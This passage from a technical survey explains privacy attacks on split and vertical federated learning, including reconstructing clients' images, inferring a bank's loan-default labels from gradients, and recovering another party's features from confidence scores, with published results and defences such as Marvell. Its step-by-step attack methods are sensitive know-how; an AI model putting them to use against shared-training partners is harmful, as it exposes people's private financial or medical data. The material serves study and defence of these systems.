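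$$\tilde x \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde x}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde f(\tilde\theta,\tilde x),\, z\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde x), \qquad \tilde\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde\theta}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde f(\tilde\theta,\tilde x),\, z\big).$$

MSE is the mean squared error. TV, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the constant λ controls how strongly the search prefers smooth images. The search ends when the invented image and the invented head together produce the observed smashed data.

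Erdoğan and colleagues tested this on small networks of their own, at the first six possible cuts. The average error of the recovered images was 0.084 for handwritten digits, 0.149 for clothing and 0.083 for CIFAR-10. They concluded that knowing the architecture is enough to obtain a client's inputs.

Three other groups, however, got poor results with UnSplit on standard networks. Zhu and colleagues ran it against ResNet-20 and a variant, but left the results out of their figures because the reconstructed images were unrecognisable at every cut. Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, report that it almost fails on CIFAR-10 once the client holds two blocks of VGG16. Xu and colleagues tried it on two more networks and got a structural similarity of only 0.171 on CIFAR-10, even at the shallowest cut.

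The obvious explanation is that matching the smashed data doesn't determine the input. Even with a one-weight head, the server can't tell a large input from a large weight, and a larger head allows far more combinations of input and weights. The preference for smooth pictures rules out some of these, but it has more to rule out as the head grows. Depth also explains part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, whose shallowest head had nine layers, but it doesn't explain the failure at Xu and colleagues' first cut.

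On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a variance of about 0.06, so a server that guessed the same grey square every time would have an error of about 0.06. UnSplit's error of 0.083, if it is on that scale, is worse. The recovered images may still have been recognisable, because a picture with the right outlines and the wrong colours can score that badly, but the original evidence was weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. UnSplit probably works to some degree on small heads, but nobody who tried it on standard heads got it to work.

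UnSplit is also slow. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with the deepest head, it took 6,930 seconds (nearly two hours) per training step, compared with 0.174 seconds for their own attack.

### Building a stand-in for the head

UnSplit uses the smashed data but not the body, whereas Gao and Zhang's pseudo-client attack (PCAT) starts from the body. The server collects a few labelled examples for the same task and trains a stand-in head f̃ on them, with the body's weights frozen. Because f̃ can only do well if the body can use its output, it should come to resemble the real head. The server doesn't need to know the real head's architecture.

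The body helps the server train a stand-in for the head with very few examples. With ten handwritten digits, one of each kind, a network that the server trained alone reached 51.33% accuracy. Attaching a stand-in to the finished body raised accuracy to 83.05%, and training the stand-in alongside the real head, using the body as it stood at each step, raised it to 90.7%. It also helped to choose examples whose labels matched those in the client's current batch, and to skip the first hundred or so batches, when the body was still changing too much to be useful.

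To recover the client's inputs, the server uses its own examples to train a decoder that maps the outputs of its stand-in for the client's model back to the inputs that produced them. It applies this decoder to the client's smashed data, then adjusts each recovered image until the stand-in's output for that image is close to what the client sent.

Gao and Zhang assume only that the server's examples come from public sources, and they show that PCAT also works with images that differ from the client's, though less well the more they differ. But in most of their experiments, the server's examples are a sample of the client's own training set, so their best results overstate how well the attack works. Xu and colleagues are therefore partly right to object that PCAT depends on having part of the private data, which would defeat the purpose of split learning.

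A more basic weakness is that many heads can produce the same output from the body. In the small medical network from earlier, the body's first step was 0.5z₁ − z₂. The real head sent (6, 2) for the patient, which gives 1. A stand-in that sent (4, 1) would also give 1, and the loss would be the same. A decoder trained on that stand-in would reconstruct the wrong input from the real head's (6, 2).

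Xu and colleagues designed their attack, FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack), to close this gap. It ignores the body and compares the stand-in's outputs directly with the smashed data. The server trains the stand-in on public images X_aux to minimise

$$\log\big(1 - D(\tilde f(X_{aux}))\big) + \big\lVert \phi(\tilde f(X_{aux})) - \phi(f(X_{priv})) \big\rVert.$$

The first term is the hijacking loss with the roles reversed. The server trains the discriminator D to give the real head's outputs a high score and trains the stand-in to match those outputs, while the client's head trains normally. The second term, the maximum mean discrepancy, applies a set of fixed functions φ to both sets of outputs and measures how far apart the average results are. FORA requires no labels and no knowledge of the head's architecture.

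For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Xu and colleagues gave the server 5,000 images from CINIC-10, a related collection, excluding pictures that occur in both. The client trained a MobileNet, a compact image network. The table gives the structural similarity between recovered and original images. The cut moves deeper into the network from left to right.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
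|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 0.171 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.108 |
| PCAT | 0.853 | 0.642 | 0.291 | 0.121 |
| FORA | 0.926 | 0.830 | 0.622 | 0.030 |

FORA did better than PCAT at the first three cuts, even though PCAT had 5% of the private data and FORA had none. At layer 4, FORA's results dropped sharply, below those of both other attacks. It stayed slightly ahead there on a measure meant to follow human perception, but all three attacks scored badly. With 1,000 public images, 2% of the size of the private set, FORA still recovered outlines and most details at layer 2.

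The choice of public images made more difference for faces. At layer 2 on CelebA, FORA reached a similarity of 0.777 with public faces from CelebA's own test set, but only 0.476 with faces from a different collection.

Xu and colleagues also tested the Gradients Scrutinizer, a detector, against both hijacking and FORA. The two attacks produced images of nearly the same quality when the client did not use the detector. Using it let the client stop the hijacking attack while the reconstructions were still poor, but the detector classified FORA as honest training.

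### SDAR: fitting the stand-in to both the body and the smashed data

Zhu and colleagues' attack, SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization), combines the two sources of information. The server trains a stand-in, which they call the simulator, to work with the body, as in PCAT, and to produce outputs that resemble the smashed data, as in FORA.

The first version of the attack has only a simulator f̃ and a decoder f̃⁻¹, much like PCAT. After each normal training step, the server freezes its part of the model, g, and draws a batch (X′, Y′) from its own labelled data. It trains the simulator to lower the classification loss ℓ(g(f̃(X′)), Y′) and the decoder to recover X′ from f̃(X′).

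This version overfits to the server's own images. The simulator reaches about as low a classification loss as the real head, and the decoder recovers those images almost perfectly. But the simulator has trained only on those images, and the features it learns work for the body but differ from the real head's. When the server feeds the real smashed data to the decoder, the reconstructed images are garbled, and more training doesn't help.

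SDAR adds two discriminators. The first, d₁, separates the simulator's outputs from the real smashed data Z. The second, d₂, separates images decoded from Z from real images in the server's collection. Let BCE(p, t) be the binary cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the estimate p is close to the target t, which here is 1 for "real" and 0 for "imitation". The discriminators minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{d_1} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_1(\tilde f(X')),\,0\big) + \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_1(Z),\,1\big),$$

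$$\mathcal{L}_{d_2} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_2(\tilde f^{-1}(Z)),\,0\big) + \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_2(X'),\,1\big).$$

The simulator and the decoder keep their old losses and each gain a penalty, weighted by the constants λ₁ and λ₂:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\tilde f} = \ell\big(g(\tilde f(X')),\,Y'\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(d_1(\tilde f(X')),\,1\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\tilde f^{-1}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(X',\,\tilde f^{-1}(\tilde f(X'))\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(d_2(\tilde f^{-1}(Z)),\,1\big).$$

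The penalty on the simulator grows when d₁ can distinguish its outputs from the client's. In the medical example, this rules out a simulator that outputs (4, 1) where the real head outputs values around (6, 2), if the difference holds across many patients. The penalty on the decoder grows when the images it makes from real smashed data don't look like photographs. In the vanilla configuration, the server also gives each example's label to the decoder and both discriminators, so that the discriminators compare images of the same class, such as cats with cats.

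The attack does not change the protocol. The server still updates the body only with the client's data and returns the correct gradient, so the joint model learns its task as usual and the client ends up with a working classifier.

The main test used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20 at split level 7, where the client holds seven of the network's nine building blocks, or 15 of its 20 layers. This is a hard case for an attacker. The mean squared error was 0.0212 for SDAR and 0.0568 for PCAT. By the yardstick of the grey square, which scores about 0.06, PCAT recovered almost nothing at this depth. SDAR's figure corresponds to a typical error of about 15% of the brightness range per pixel, and its images are clearly recognisable. Zhu and colleagues judged them only slightly worse than those from hijacking. (The attack's error at other depths and widths, and with several clients, belongs to the choice of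 the cut.)

In that test, however, the server had as many labelled images as the client, drawn from the same collection. Few real servers would be so well supplied. Zhu and colleagues therefore reduced the server's share, and the attack held up well:

- With auxiliary data equal to 10% of the client's set, the error was 0.0248.
- At 5%, it was 0.0297, still about half of PCAT's error with the full amount.
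- With the full amount but no knowledge of the head's architecture, it was 0.0258.

Missing classes increased the error somewhat more. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.0220 to 0.0329 when the server had no examples of ten of the hundred classes.

To find out which parts matter, Zhu and colleagues removed them one at a time, again at level 7 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.0212 |
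| Without labels as an extra input | 0.0229 |
| Without d₂ | 0.0234 |
| Without d₁ | 0.0579 |
| Without either discriminator | 0.0607 |

Nearly all of SDAR's gain comes from d₁, although the SDAR paper calls every component crucial. The labels and d₂ each lower the error by about as much as it varies between runs. Without d₁, the attack does about as well as the grey square. SDAR therefore depends on d₁'s comparison with the smashed data, which the server receives in every configuration, so a client that keeps its labels to itself should not expect its inputs to be much safer.

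### What the server must know beforehand

| Attack | Sends false gradients | Auxiliary data | Needs the head's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space hijacking | yes | similar inputs, no labels | no |
| UnSplit | no | none | yes |
| PCAT | no | a few labelled examples for the same task | no |
| FORA | no | similar inputs, no labels | no |
| SDAR | no | labelled examples from the client's classes | no |

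Cihangiroglu and colleagues regard SDAR as the strongest passive attack, but it hasn't been compared directly with FORA. Zhu and colleagues compared SDAR with hijacking, UnSplit and PCAT, and Xu and colleagues compared FORA with the same three, but the two studies used different networks and measures. The two attacks also have different requirements. SDAR can't use auxiliary data with classes that the client doesn't have, so a server with CIFAR-100 couldn't use it to attack a client with CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues list passive attacks with unlabelled data as an open question, but FORA is already such an attack for shallow and medium cuts.

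All five attacks need either similar data or the head's architecture. Whether a server could succeed with neither is unknown, though Zhu and colleagues suspect it would be very hard. A client can't rely much on that difficulty, because the two sides normally agree on the task before training, so the server knows what kind of data to collect.

### Text and medical scans

The experiments described so far all use small images. Attacks on language models follow the same two approaches that Liu and colleagues distinguish in their survey. The server either searches for an input that reproduces the messages or trains a network to reverse the head. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack called EIA, which uses the smashed data and can take either approach. It also describes DLG, which starts with made-up inputs and labels and adjusts them until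 they produce the observed gradients. A third attack, BiSR, uses both smashed data and gradients, and reconstructs text better than attacks that use only one. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) mentions an audit of a deployed split-training system that mixed decoy rows with real ones. The returned gradient revealed which rows were decoys, a leak that the system's own privacy check had missed.

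In the vanilla configuration, the server learns nothing new from the gradients because it computes them itself from the smashed data, the label and its own weights. Attacks that use both the smashed data and the gradients gain extra information only where the client computes part of the gradient, as in the U-shaped configuration. In the vanilla configuration, recovering text matters only for tasks whose labels don't already contain the text, such as sorting letters by subject.

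*DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) tests reconstruction of medical images in split-federated training, where the main server receives the same smashed data as a vanilla server. The attacker learns from pairs of smashed data and original scans. This is a stronger assumption than any in the table, because a server doesn't normally have such pairs, although it could produce them by enrolling its own client and using the shared head. The test covers only the first round of training, and a low leak there is weak evidence that later rounds leak little. Erdoğan and colleagues found that trained heads leaked somewhat more than untrained ones, and SDAR's error kept falling as training went on.

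## Vertical split learning: how a party without labels infers them

A bank knows which of its customers defaulted on a loan, and a retailer knows what the same people buy. They train a model together to predict defaults. The retailer runs the head on its purchase records, and the bank runs the body and compares the output with its labels. The bank must keep those labels secret from the retailer, a feature holder.

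According to *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SplitSpy), in the usual commercial arrangement the feature holder supplies data for a fee and the label holder owns the finished model. A dishonest feature holder could sell the inferred labels or use them to build a competing business. For example, a retailer that offers its own store credit would have an obvious use for a list of defaulters.

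The retailer can try to infer the labels from the cut-layer gradients, which it receives separately for each customer in each training step. It can also use the head it keeps, which was trained to help predict the label.

### The label in the gradient

For a yes-or-no label, let s = g(z) be the body's raw score and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) the predicted probability of default. The usual loss is L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). Since dp/ds = p(1 − p),

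$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \left(-\frac{y}{p} + \frac{1-y}{1-p}\right)p(1-p) = p - y.$$

Multiplying by the derivative of the score with respect to z gives the cut-layer gradient stated earlier, (p − y)∇g(z).

Suppose the model gives two customers the same 5% chance of default, and only one defaults. The factor p − y is −0.95 for the defaulter and 0.05 for the other. If ∇g(z) is (2, −1) for both, the retailer receives (−1.9, 0.95) for the defaulter and (0.1, −0.05) for the customer who repaid. The defaulter's gradient is 19 times as long and points the opposite way. Li and colleagues built one attack that uses the gradient's length and another that uses its direction.

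**The norm attack** ranks customers by the length of their gradients and treats those with the longest as defaulters. Li and colleagues measure its success by the leak AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A leak AUC of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the classes completely. On Criteo, a collection of online-advertising records, the leak AUC was above 0.9 at every point they checked in the first 500 training steps.

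This attack works if the model is less sure about positives than about negatives and if ∇g(z) is about equally long for both. The classes can be the same size, although Kariyappa and Qureshi write in *ExPLoit* that one must be much rarer than the other. An example in Li and colleagues' appendix shows this. Half of the examples are positive and lie between 0 and 1. Of the negatives, 10% lie in the same range and 90% lie between 1 and 2. The best possible model gives everything in the lower range a 10/11 probability of being positive, so |p − y| is 1/11 for every positive and 0 for 90% of negatives. If ∇g(z) is equally long for all examples, the leak AUC is 0.9. Loan defaults are probably harder to recognise than repayments, since many people who look risky repay. If both classes were equally hard to recognise, the gradient lengths would overlap and the attack would fail.

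**The direction attack** uses the sign of p − y, which is negative for a defaulter and positive for anyone else. If the vectors ∇g(z) for any two customers form an acute angle, two gradients from the same class also form an acute angle, and two from different classes form an obtuse one. For each customer, the retailer can count how many of the other gradients form an acute angle with that customer's gradient. If more than half do, the customer belongs to the larger class, and the retailer only needs to know that most people repay to tell which class that is.

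Li and colleagues made the attack easier in their measurements by giving the attacker the gradient of one known positive example. The leak AUC on Criteo was then 1, which means complete leakage.

Li and colleagues observed the acute angles throughout training and explained them by the activation functions, whose slopes are never negative. But the weights between those functions can be negative. A body that computes |z| from two such functions has a slope of 1 at z = 1 and −1 at z = −1, so two customers who both repaid could get opposite gradients. If the body is a single layer, ∇g(z) is the same for everyone and the attack always sorts customers correctly. For deeper bodies, the attack depends on a pattern that Li and colleagues found in their experiments but that need not hold in every network. If the classes are equally large and the retailer knows no labels, the attack can still sort the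 customers into two groups but can't tell which group is which class.

With more than two classes, the sign of the gradient reveals the label only if the label holder has no trainable layers. In some vertical systems, the label holder just adds up the class scores that the other parties send. The gradient then has one entry per class, p_i − y_i, and only the entry for the true class is negative. If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Fu and colleagues recovered every training label in all six of their datasets by finding the negative entry. A bank that wants to protect its labels therefore needs trainable layers of its own.

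### Marvell: noise in the direction that matters

The bank can add random noise to each gradient before sending it. If the noise averages zero, the head still learns in the right direction on average, though more slowly. But a gradient may have hundreds of entries, and noise spread evenly over all of them hardly disturbs the one direction that separates the classes. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs, Li and colleagues found that the direction attack still had a leak AUC above 0.9 after they added a great deal of this noise.

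Their defence, Marvell, chooses the shape of the noise. It aims to protect against every possible way of scoring a single gradient, including ways that nobody has tried. Let ε be the sum of the two KL divergences (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the noisy gradients of the positives and those of the negatives. For ε below 4, no score can have a leak AUC above

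$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{8}.$$

At ε = 1, the ceiling is 0.875. To lower it to about 0.6, the bank has to bring ε down to 0.04.

Marvell minimizes ε within a fixed noise budget. To make this problem solvable, Li and colleagues assume that each class's gradients follow a normal distribution. The best noise then has a component along the line between the average negative and average positive gradients, plus a component spread evenly over all directions for whichever class varies less. The bank sets the budget as a multiple of the squared distance between the two averages. With a multiple of four, both attacks on ISIC fell to a leak AUC of about 0.5. The gradients that the feature holder computes at its first layer, which had leaked the labels without noise, also stopped leaking them.

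Adding noise to the gradients makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues report the trade-off between performance and leakage as curves, each from more than 20 training runs. At the same test performance, Marvell almost always leaked less than noise spread evenly in all directions. They also tested a simpler method, which adds noise along each gradient's own line so that all gradients have the same expected length. It sometimes did as well as Marvell, but it has no setting for adjusting the balance between accuracy and secrecy.

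All these measurements treat each batch separately, but a real feature holder sees the same customers in every pass through the data. On ISIC, training took 1,000 passes. The noise is new each time and averages out, while the sign of p − y never changes for a given customer. A retailer that added up each customer's gradients over many passes might therefore recover the label that the noise hides in any single gradient. Li and colleagues leave the use of remembered gradients as an open question. Until it is answered, a low leak AUC per batch is weak evidence that the labels are safe over a whole training run. Marvell also covers only yes-or-no labels.

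### Model completion: finishing the network from the head

The retailer can also infer labels from its head, which the gradients have trained, instead of from individual gradients. In passive model completion, the attack by Fu and colleagues, the retailer trains honestly to the end. It then adds its own layers on top of the head and trains the combined model on a few customers whose labels it knows. It also uses semi-supervised learning, in which the model predicts labels for the unlabelled customers and trains on those predictions.

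Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the few labels it needs from its own employees. For example, the retailer could ask staff who are customers of the bank whether they have ever defaulted. But such labels are not always available. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that nobody can tell from an advertising record whether the user later bought the product, so an attacker couldn't hire people to label the records by hand.

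In active model completion, the retailer also changes how it updates its head during training. For each weight, it takes a larger step if the current update has the same sign as the previous one, and a smaller step if the sign has flipped. The retailer's head then improves faster than the other parties' heads, so the body comes to rely on it more and the head learns more about the labels. This departs from the protocol, but only inside the retailer's own computers.

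In the experiments, the attacker and the label holder each had about half of the features, such as the left or right half of every photograph. The table gives the share of labels inferred correctly, except for the breast-tissue results, which are F1 scores. For CIFAR-100, a label counts as correct if it is among the attacker's five best guesses. The last column shows the joint model's performance on new examples.

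| Dataset | Known labels | Passive, training set | Active, training set | Passive, new examples | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.802 | 0.848 | 0.630 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 0.627 | 0.673 | 0.432 | 0.751 |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 0.721 | 0.782 | 0.544 | 0.737 |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.717 |
| Criteo | 100 | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.679 | 0.713 |
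| Breast tissue | 70 | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.834 |

The attack's accuracy comes mostly from the trained head. With 40 CIFAR-10 labels, the attacker inferred 80% of the training labels correctly using the trained head, but only 17% using an untrained one. Ten labels, one per class, were enough for 66%. The active version raised the attacker's accuracy by up to six percentage points for photographs but by less than one for text and advertising records. It lowered the joint model's accuracy by at most 1.4 points and sometimes raised it, so a label holder would be unlikely to notice the attack.

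The attacker still needs useful features of its own. On Criteo, the passive attack hardly worked when the attacker had an eighth of the features, though the active one reached about 60%.

Adding noise to the gradients or otherwise changing them is a poor defence here, because the attack weakens only as the head gets worse, and the joint model needs a good head. Fu and colleagues tried to reduce the active attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25%. Rounding the gradients to a few fixed values achieved this, but the joint model's accuracy fell from 81% to about 60%. With a method that combines noise with sending only some of the gradient values, the joint model's accuracy fell to about 40%.

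### Clustering: one known label per class

Liu and Lyu's attack needs fewer labels and no training. For a body with one layer of weights W, the gradient for a customer is (ŷ − y)W, where ŷ is the list of predicted class probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Two customers of the same class have the same y, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions.

The attacker scales all gradients to the same length and groups them with k-means, using one labelled gradient per class as the starting centres. The algorithm assigns each gradient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each group takes the label of its starting example. If the classes differ clearly in size, as with defaults, the attacker can label the groups by size, without labelled examples.

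This attack recovered every training label in six image datasets, including CIFAR-100, when the cut was close to the output. With the cut right after the first layer, it still recovered at least 96% of the labels in four of the six, but only 75% in CIFAR-10 and 22% in CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%. Gradients shrink as the model converges, so Liu and Lyu recommend collecting them early.

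They also tested two common defences. When the label holder deleted up to 90% of the gradient values, starting with the smallest, the attack was as accurate as before. Differentially private training stopped it only at noise levels that also ruined the joint model. At most noise levels, the attacker's guesses were more accurate than the model's own predictions. This is possible because the gradients depend on the true labels, while the predictions don't.

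The same clustering also works after training on the head's outputs, the smashed data. It recovered over 99% of the training labels for CIFAR-10 and for two yes-or-no tasks, but only 62% for pictures of clothing. Its success depends on how well the head separates the classes, as in model completion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that such head-based attacks succeed largely because features and labels are naturally aligned.

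### ExPLoit: replaying the bank's side

Kariyappa and Qureshi's attack treats everything the bank hides as unknowns to solve for. The retailer records the smashed data and the gradient for every customer. It invents a body g′ and a label y′ for each customer, works out the gradients that these would have produced, and adjusts both until its gradients match the real ones. The attack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_z L - \nabla_z L' \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_{ce}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[H(y', p')]}{H(P_y)} \;+\; \lambda_p\, D_{KL}(P_y \,\Vert\, P_{y'}).$$

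The first term measures the mismatch between real and invented gradients. In the second term, H(y′, p′) is the cross-entropy between the invented labels and the predictions p′ of the invented body. It is small when the labels are clear-cut and the predictions agree with them. Dividing by H(P_y), the entropy of the label distribution, makes tasks with different numbers of classes comparable. The third term keeps the share of each class close to its known share P_y. The constants λ weight the last two terms. The retailer can't check its guesses against true labels, so it runs the attack with up to 500 settings and keeps the result with the smallest gradient mismatch.

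This requires no labelled customers, but the retailer must know how many classes there are and roughly how common each one is. It could take the default rate from published statistics. If the classes are equally common, it also needs one known label per class to match the groups to the classes. The published accuracies hold only if it matches them correctly.

After ten passes of joint training, the attack recovered over 99% of the labels for clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, and 94% for CIFAR-100. It also recovered over 99% on Criteo after five passes, but this is less impressive because about 90% of the labels there are "no". Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower after only one pass (31%), when the bank's real body was still changing quickly, and when the label holder had a larger body (66% after ten passes). The last two terms of the formula are essential for harder tasks. Without them, accuracy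 fell to 20% on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed on CIFAR-10. UnSplit's label inference matches gradients without such terms, and in the same tests it did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

Kariyappa and Qureshi conclude that ExPLoit is far better than earlier attacks. In their tests, model completion with four labelled examples per class reached 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15% on CIFAR-100. But their clustering baseline uses the smashed data rather than the gradients. Liu and Lyu report that clustering the gradients is much simpler than ExPLoit and at least as accurate with the same cut, so an attacker with one label per class has little reason to use a more complex attack.

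Ordinary noise protects against ExPLoit, but how much accuracy the model loses depends on the dataset. On clothing pictures, noise lowered the attack's accuracy by 52 points and the model's by only 2. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack's accuracy by 79 points and the model's by 38.

### Trying every assignment of labels

*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a label enumeration attack that requires neither labelled examples nor knowledge of how common each class is.

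1. The retailer groups its customers by their purchase features alone, into as many clusters as there are classes.
2. It lists every way of assigning the labels to the clusters. With two classes there are two ways, and with n classes there are n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).
3. For each assignment, it copies its untrained head, adds an output layer, and trains this model for one round as if the assignment were true.
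4. It compares the resulting gradient for the head's weights with the one from its first real round with the bank, and keeps the assignment whose gradient points in the most similar direction.
5. It trains the chosen model to the end and uses it to predict labels.

The comparison uses only the total gradient for the head's weights, so the attack can also work in protocols that use encryption to hide individual customers' gradients.

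With a neural network trained on breast-cancer records, the correct assignment produced a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the real one, while the wrong assignment's gradient scored −0.70 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Comparing the weights of finished models would be less reliable, because with logistic regression, a simpler model, the wrong assignment's weights were closer to the real ones than the correct assignment's.

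With ten classes, testing every assignment of labels to clusters would require 3,628,800 simulated models. Jiang and colleagues also give a version that assigns labels to two clusters at a time, which takes 90 + 56 + 30 + 12 + 2 = 190 models. For handwritten digits, this version ran in 82 minutes on a desktop computer, while testing every assignment would take about three years. With only two classes, the attack took 0.4 seconds on the breast-cancer records and 12 seconds on 150,000 loan records.

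In split training with neural networks, the attack correctly inferred 92% to 96% of the breast-cancer labels. It inferred 98% of the digit labels when the data contained three different digits and 83% when it contained all ten. On the loan records, the data most like the bank and retailer example, it reached 94%. However, these records have about ten good borrowers for every bad one, so a retailer that guessed "no default" for everyone would be right about 91% of the time. With logistic regression, the attack scored 81%, worse than that guess.

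Jiang and colleagues report a large improvement over model completion, but they ran model completion without the labelled examples it needs, so its predictions were random.

The attack also depends on the bank's body starting with only positive weights, as the attacker's added layer does. Networks normally start with a mixture of positive and negative weights. Suppose the body has a single weight v and its first prediction is p = 0.5 for everyone. The gradient is then (p − y)v, where y is the label. Swapping the two labels reverses the gradient's sign, and so does changing the sign of v, so a retailer that doesn't know the sign of v can't tell which label is which.

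With two classes, the retailer learns only how the labels match the clusters from the bank's gradient. It gets the clusters from its own data. When the attacker had only one feature of the loan records, its clusters were no better than chance, and it inferred only 51% of the labels. The bank can hide the match by secretly renaming the labels before training, but this doesn't help if the attacker knows a few labels or if one class is much larger. For defaults, the retailer could label the clusters by their size, without the gradient.

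### Labels that are amounts

The bank might instead predict how much money it will lose on each loan. With the squared-error loss ½(g(z) − y)², the gradient is (g(z) − y)∇g(z). Its length and sign depend on the size and direction of the prediction error, but there are no classes to sort customers into.

A few known labels may still expose the rest. In the two-weight network introduced at the start, the client sent z = 6 and received a gradient of 1. If it knows that the label was 1, it can solve (6v − 1)v = 1 for the server's weight, which gives 0.5 or −1/3, and a second known label shows which is correct. The label of every other example in the batch is then vz minus the gradient divided by v. A real body has far too many weights to solve for this way, so the attacker would have to fit a substitute, as ExPLoit does, or complete the head with an output layer for amounts. The experiments described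 above all use class labels, so it is unknown how accurately either method would infer amounts.

### After training: no gradients, but the head remains

When the bank uses the finished model on a new applicant, the retailer runs the head and sends the smashed data but receives nothing back, so the norm and direction attacks, gradient clustering and ExPLoit no longer work. But the retailer may already have used these attacks during training, and Fu and colleagues note that the inferred labels can serve as the known labels for model completion. A retailer that starts without any labels can therefore end up with a complete model.

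Model completion and clustering of smashed data are still possible because they need only the head, the retailer's own records and usually a few known labels. Label enumeration needs the gradient from the first round of training, but after the retailer uses that gradient to choose an assignment of labels, the resulting model can label new people without the bank. Model completion and clustering are usually less accurate for new people than for those in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of passive model completion fell from 80% on training examples to 63% on new ones, and that of clustering smashed data fell from over 99% to 72%. For text and advertising records, model completion was about as accurate on new examples as on training examples.

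For new applicants, the retailer obtains a forecast of whether they will default. It can make such forecasts for anyone whose purchases it records, including people who have never dealt with the bank. The retailer keeps this ability if the bank ends the contract, unless the contract requires it to delete the head and the bank can check that it has. Inferred labels can also be the first step towards planting a backdoor.

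## Vertical split learning: how one party recovers another's features

The bank can also be the attacker, since it may want the retailer's purchase records. *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) considers the label holder better placed to attack than a feature holder, because it has far more information. The label holder can also collude with some feature holders against another, which leaves fewer columns unknown.

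### Solving for features from the scores

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, studied what the bank can learn from a finished model's predictions. In their setup, the bank has its own columns, the weights of the whole model, and the confidence scores (the probabilities the model assigns to each class). It receives no smashed data, so encrypting that data wouldn't stop the attack.

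Logistic regression is a network with a single layer. For each class k, it multiplies the features by that class's weights and adds up the products to get a raw score s_k. The confidence score is then

$$v_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \ln v_k - \ln v_{k+1} = s_k - s_{k+1}.$$

The denominator cancels, and each pair of neighbouring classes gives the bank one linear equation in the unknown features.

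In Luo and colleagues' example, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A financial technology company knows the customer's deposit d and how often the customer shops online, n. The model has three classes and these weights:

| Class | Age | Income | Deposit | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

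The scores are 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. For the first two classes, the difference between the logarithms is 2.334. The bank's own columns contribute 0.02 × 25 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = −0.1, which it moves to the other side. Doing the same for the second and third classes gives

$$0.0003\,d + 0.01\,n = 2.434, \qquad -0.0002\,d + 0.03\,n = -1.511.$$

The solution is d ≈ 8,012 and n ≈ 3.05. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the small error comes from rounding the scores.

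With c classes there are c − 1 equations, so the bank can solve for at most c − 1 unknown features. The equations must also be independent. If the second pair's weight differences for the unknown features were a multiple of the first pair's, the second equation would add no information. With two classes, such as "default" and "no default", the bank can recover one unknown feature exactly. On a dataset of electric-drive signals with 11 classes, the attack recovered ten unknown features without error.

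When there are too many unknowns for a unique solution, the attack picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Luo and colleagues report that this can still be much better than random guessing, which is a weak baseline. On their credit-card data, scaled to run from 0 to 1, most values are so small that guessing zero for every value would have a mean squared error of about 0.07, judging by the bound they report.

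Rounding the scores to one decimal place defeats the equation attack, while rounding to three hardly affects it. In ordinary split learning, however, the bank runs the last layers and sees the exact scores. The retailer is protected there because the bank doesn't have the head's weights. Luo and colleagues assume that the parties release the trained model so that the bank can check it and explain its decisions, which would remove that protection.

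### A generator for neural networks

A deep network doesn't give linear equations, and many different inputs can produce the same scores. For this case, Luo and colleagues designed the generative regression network. The bank collects predictions for many customers, perhaps over a month, and trains a generator G that takes the bank's own features and some random numbers r and outputs a guess at the missing features. The bank runs the joint model F on its own features and the guess, and adjusts G to minimise

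$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell\big(F(x^t_{bank},\, G(x^t_{bank}, r^t)),\, v^t\big) + \Omega(G),$$

where v^t are the real scores for customer t, ℓ measures the mismatch, and Ω penalises guesses that vary too widely. The bank needs no examples of the retailer's columns. Because one generator has to fit every customer's scores, it can pick up relationships between the known and unknown columns, such as larger deposits among people with higher incomes.

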